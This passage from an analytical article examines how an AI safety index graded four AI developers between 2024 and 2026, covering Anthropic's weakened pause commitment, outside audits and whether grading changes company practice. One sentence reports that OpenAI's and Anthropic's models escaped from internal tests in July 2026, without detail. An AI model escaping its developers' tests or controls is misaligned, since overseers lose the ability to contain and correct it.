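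Anthropic and OpenAI gained almost as much in that edition, so the grading probably explains much of the recovery. Google DeepMind had also completed the survey for the first time, which gave reviewers more evidence about its outside testing. An index published twice a year can easily miss a delay of this kind. Reviewers can grade the tests once the company publishes them, but customers who used the model earlier did so without that information.

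Meta improved its score by publishing more. In December 2025, the institute advised Meta to clarify who decides on deployment, improve its risk assessments and answer the survey. In April 2026, Meta published a fuller framework, which added loss of control as a risk and made its Chief AI Officer responsible for approving deployment. It also ran more tests and answered the survey for the first time.

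Its letter grades show roughly where the gain came from:

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | D- | D+ | +0.10 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- | +0.07 |
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | +0.05 |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ | +0.05 |
| Existential safety | F | F | 0 |
| Current harms | D+ | D- | -0.10 |

These effects add up to 0.17. The published gain was 0.22, and the two figures differ because letter grades don't show the exact scores. Meta's gain would have been larger if its current harms score had not fallen. That fall came in the edition that added an indicator for serious incidents, and reviewers cited the New Mexico verdict on children's safety.

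### Why Anthropic stayed first after weakening its pause commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the hardest decision to reconcile with the company's score. The earlier version committed Anthropic to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. The new version commits it only to consider a pause, and makes that depend partly on competitors.

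The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more ambitious. For instance, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

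Anthropic may defend a decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from competitors, and that stopping wouldn't remove that danger. It says it hopes to spread the stronger measures through example, research and advocacy. GovAI accepted much of this as candid, but outsiders now have no fixed point at which they can say Anthropic should have stopped.

The panel criticised the change severely, yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-. The rise may have been very small, because Anthropic's exact score in December 2025 was 2.65 and a B- starts at 2.7.

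This is partly because the index no longer has a separate indicator for pause commitments. In 2024, the frameworks domain included a "conditional pauses" indicator, and the panel complained that no company had defined its conditions well enough. Since then, reviewers have had to consider pauses under broader headings such as risk treatment and risk governance.

Anthropic also added measures that reviewers wanted. An outside party reviews Anthropic's procedures about once a year, a change the Future of Life Institute describes as positive. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. A separate compliance framework, last updated in March 2026, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

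Google DeepMind also weakened its commitments but made no such additions to offset this, and its grade fell from a C+ to a C. The institute says the company effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers still objected to its unclear authority and lack of an audit.

OpenAI and Meta had weakened their commitments too, so Anthropic had no rival among the four that could gain from having kept its promise.

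The frameworks domain counts for only a sixth of the total. If Anthropic's frameworks score had been a full letter grade lower, its overall score would have dropped from 2.66 to about 2.49, still above OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic would have lost first place through this domain alone only if its frameworks score had fallen by nearly 2.3 points, from a B- to roughly an F. A reader who considers the pause commitment the most important promise a company can make would do better to look at the frameworks themselves, because that promise has very little weight in the overall score.

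### What has happened since June 2026

The index only uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from internal tests in July. The escapes are directly relevant to two indicators, one on serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and one on how companies monitor and control models used internally.

The companies' positions on slowing down have also developed. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they favour being able to slow down or stop work on more capable models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also supported a pause. The institute points out that these statements depend on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

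Anthropic has since taken a small step alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

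These decisions are most relevant to the existential safety domain. A panel could consider the delay under existential safety strategy and the 14-day wait under internal monitoring and control. The pause on releases is a safeguard against misuse, so it fits better under risk treatment in the frameworks domain. It may affect that indicator only if Anthropic writes a lasting rule into its policy, because the domain covers published frameworks rather than individual decisions.

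The delay is evidence of what a company does in practice, since the company loses time against its competitors, but it is short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A panel would have to decide whether to give credit for the precedent or for the effect.

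Outside audits could also change the ranking. The White House has set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer. The most relevant indicator is independent review of safety evaluations, part of risk assessment, on which none of the four companies showed much in June. Auditing also comes under risk governance in the frameworks domain.

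The scope of an audit matters more than whether a company hires an auditor. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures might never assess the quality of its tests for biological weapons risks. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to commission a yearly audit of their compliance with the law. To address the panel's complaint about risk assessment, an auditor would need access to the tests and freedom to report weaknesses.

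Microsoft's draft code of conduct also came after June, but the index doesn't grade Microsoft.

### Whether grading changes the companies

Companies seem to have become more willing to answer the institute's survey. In 2024 OpenAI refused to take part, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to documents they had already published. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in 2026. The survey exists only for the index, so the index is the obvious reason they answered. Answering takes little effort, though, and companies can stop. xAI answered the first three surveys and skipped the fourth after three poor grades.

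The institute has also made a prediction of sorts that readers can check. In July 2025 it listed ways in which each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". These are some of them, with the position a year later:

| Company | Suggestion in July 2025 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Shared details in the survey |
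| Meta | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | Shared details in the survey |
| Meta | Do more risk assessment and publish the results | Did more testing, but still had gaps |
| Google DeepMind | Coordinate its safety team with Google's policy team | Reviewers still saw a gap between words and lobbying |
| All | Publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as humans | No explicit strategy from any of the four |

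Companies made the most progress on the institute's suggestions when they could satisfy it with a document or a questionnaire, and the least when they would have had to solve a hard problem or change the parent company's politics.

Even the successes may have other causes. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, so Anthropic had a legal reason to work on its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its own policy only after journalists revealed its very restrictive non-disparagement agreements. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven months before the first index, Meta promised to publish a safety framework.

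The wording of the newer frameworks also suggests that the law shaped them. Anthropic's compliance framework takes its figures for deaths and financial damage from the definition used in California's SB 53. Meta promises in its framework to provide a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. The institute links the latest round of frameworks to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU. Lawyers preparing for those deadlines would have written much of this text even if nobody had graded it.

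Another way to look for an effect is to compare the first edition's grades with the latest. The last column averages the change for the four companies, using the point value of each letter:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | D+ to B+ | D- to B- | D to B- | F to D+ | +1.75 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ to B- | D- to C+ | D- to C | F to C- | +1.50 |
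| Governance and accountability | C+ to B | D+ to C | D+ to C- | D- to D+ | +0.60 |
| Risk assessment | C+ to C+ | C to C+ | C to C+ | D+ to D+ | +0.15 |
| Existential safety | D+ to D+ | D- to D+ | D to D | F to F | +0.15 |
| Current harms | B- to B- | D+ to C | C+ to C | D to D- | +0.03 |

The gains are mostly in what companies write and disclose. Anthropic's letter grades for risk assessment, existential safety and current harms are the same as in 2024. Meta's changed only in current harms, where its grade is slightly lower.

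This is suggestive, but changes in the indicators exaggerate the contrast. Information sharing gained three indicators in December 2025, including one that a company can satisfy by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An unchanged grade can also hide new work, because models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026 and a company may have needed much more testing to keep the same C+. Meta, for example, got a D+ for risk assessment both times, although it tested Muse Spark for loss of control and had not tested its 2024 model for dangerous autonomy.

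Anthropic also gave up practices that graders had just praised. In July 2025, the institute commended it for not training its models on users' data. Anthropic changed that default the following month, and reviewers marked it down in December. The July edition also praised Anthropic as the only company to have run a trial of whether people could do more biological harm with its flagship model. Anthropic ran no such trial on the models that the next two panels assessed, though it ran one on Opus 4.6 in between.

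These reversals suggest that a better grade is worth less to a company than useful training data or a faster release. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation allows competition to override safety. If he is right, a scorecard can do little to counter that competition unless customers, employees or regulators act on it.

Scorecards may still have effects that grades don't capture. A safety researcher inside Meta could use an F to argue for a bigger budget, and legislators could use the institute's criticisms when they write audit rules. Neither would be easy to see in public documents. So far, there is good evidence that grading gets companies to answer questions, reasonable evidence that it encourages them to publish more, and little evidence that it gets them to run an expensive test or hold back a model.
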